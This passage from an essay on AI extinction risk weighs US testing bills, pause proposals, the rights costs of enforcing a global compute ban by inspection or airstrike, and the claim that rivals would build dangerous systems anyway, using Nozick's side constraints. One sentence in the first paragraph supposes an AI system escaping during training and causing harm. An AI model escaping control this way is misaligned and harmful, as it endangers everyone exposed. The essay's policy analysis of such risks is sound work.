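US bills have focused on testing before release. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million for each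 day of violation. Congress had not passed it a year later. Both bills apply mainly to finished systems, but a system that escaped during training could cause harm before anyone decided whether to release it.

None of these proposals would require developers to pay the people they endanger. Soares's apocalypse insurance would, but nobody has turned it into a bill.

The calls to slow down are weaker than any of the four bans. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that there was no pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the proposal for outside evaluators.

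Under this argument, slowing down makes a project permissible only if developers use the time to reduce the risk far enough. Suppose a project carries a 10% risk of extinction today and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. A two-year delay would lower the risk to 8.1%. This would save over 150 million lives in expectation, but the project would still be impermissible if P1 to P4 are true.

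### The dangers of enforcement

Someone has to enforce a ban, and the enforcers can violate rights too. Enforcement of a national law would mostly use ordinary means such as licences, inspections, fines and court orders. These restrict a few companies and put hardly anyone in physical danger.

A worldwide ban might require much more. Sixteen chips, the threshold in the draft treaty, might cost half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to watch universities and small businesses as well as giant data centres. As methods improved and dangerous systems needed fewer chips, they would have to watch even more people. Rothbard asks who will protect people from a state that has no competitors and judges its own conduct. His worry applies strongly here, because a permanent global authority over computing could itself become a form of permanent disempowerment. The International Atomic Energy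 Agency shows that international inspection need not have this result, but it monitors uranium and plutonium, which few people need, while computer chips are everywhere.

Military enforcement is harder to justify. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Suppose such a strike carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that would kill a quarter of humanity, adding an average of 1 in 4,000 to each person's risk of death. At $1 million per life, the attackers would owe each person on Earth $250, or about $2 trillion in total, and no one could compensate the dead. By P1, the strike would be as impermissible as the project it was meant to stop.

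A defender of the strike could say that self-defence sometimes permits people to endanger bystanders, and it probably does if the danger to them is small compared with the threat. But a developer who says it is racing to protect humanity from a worse system will make the same claim, and it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other without comparing the risks. The argument for prohibition therefore supports a ban enforced by law much more securely than one enforced by war.

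### If rivals build it anyway

AI companies often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. This argument can seem to satisfy P1, because Nozick's test for full compensation compares how victims fare with how they would have fared without the act. Suppose company A imposes a 1% risk of extinction, and company B would impose the same risk if A stopped. A can argue that its project leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it owes nothing.

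But B can say the same about A. Together they expose everyone to the danger, yet neither owes anyone compensation. By the same reasoning, two gunmen who shot a man at the same moment could both go free, because each could say that the victim would have died anyway. The test has to compare the victim's position with one in which nobody wrongfully harms him. Nozick noticed a related problem with blackmail, where another blackmailer might have found the secret and charged more, but he decided that stating his rule precisely enough to avoid the problem was not worth the effort. It is worth the effort for AI, because so many developers defend themselves by saying that others would create the danger anyway.

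The claim about rivals is stronger as an objection to a ban than as an excuse for a company. Suppose a careful company in one country runs a 1% risk and a foreign rival runs a 2% risk. If the risks are independent, the total is about 3%. If the first country bans its company and nothing else changes, the total falls to 2%, so the ban raises the total risk only if it pushes the rival's risk above about 3%. That could happen if the rival hired the company's researchers or no longer had a more careful competitor to copy. But a rival without a close competitor might instead spend more time on safety, which could lower its risk. People who raise the objection need evidence about which effect is larger, but they often treat the answer as obvious.

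On the view that only minimizing total risk matters, everything depends on that answer. If the ban raised the rival's risk to 4%, this view implies that the government should let its company continue, and perhaps fund it, and that the company would be doing nothing wrong.

On a view built on side constraints, the company may not impose an uncompensated risk of extinction on everyone, whatever its rival does. The government has a right to stop it, but P5 does not establish a duty to do so. If a ban would put its citizens in more danger, a government that exists to protect them could reasonably wait and seek an agreement with the other country to ban both projects together. But it may not build the dangerous system itself, or pay the company to build it, in order to finish before the rival, because it would then be imposing the risk and not just failing to prevent it.

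This difference may disappear when the stakes are extreme. Nozick left open whether people may break a constraint to avoid a catastrophe, and extinction is the clearest example of one. If they may, a government or company could justify a dangerous project by showing that it was the only way to prevent a more dangerous one. But it would have to show this, and the leading developers can't all be right if each claims to be the careful developer that the world needs to win.
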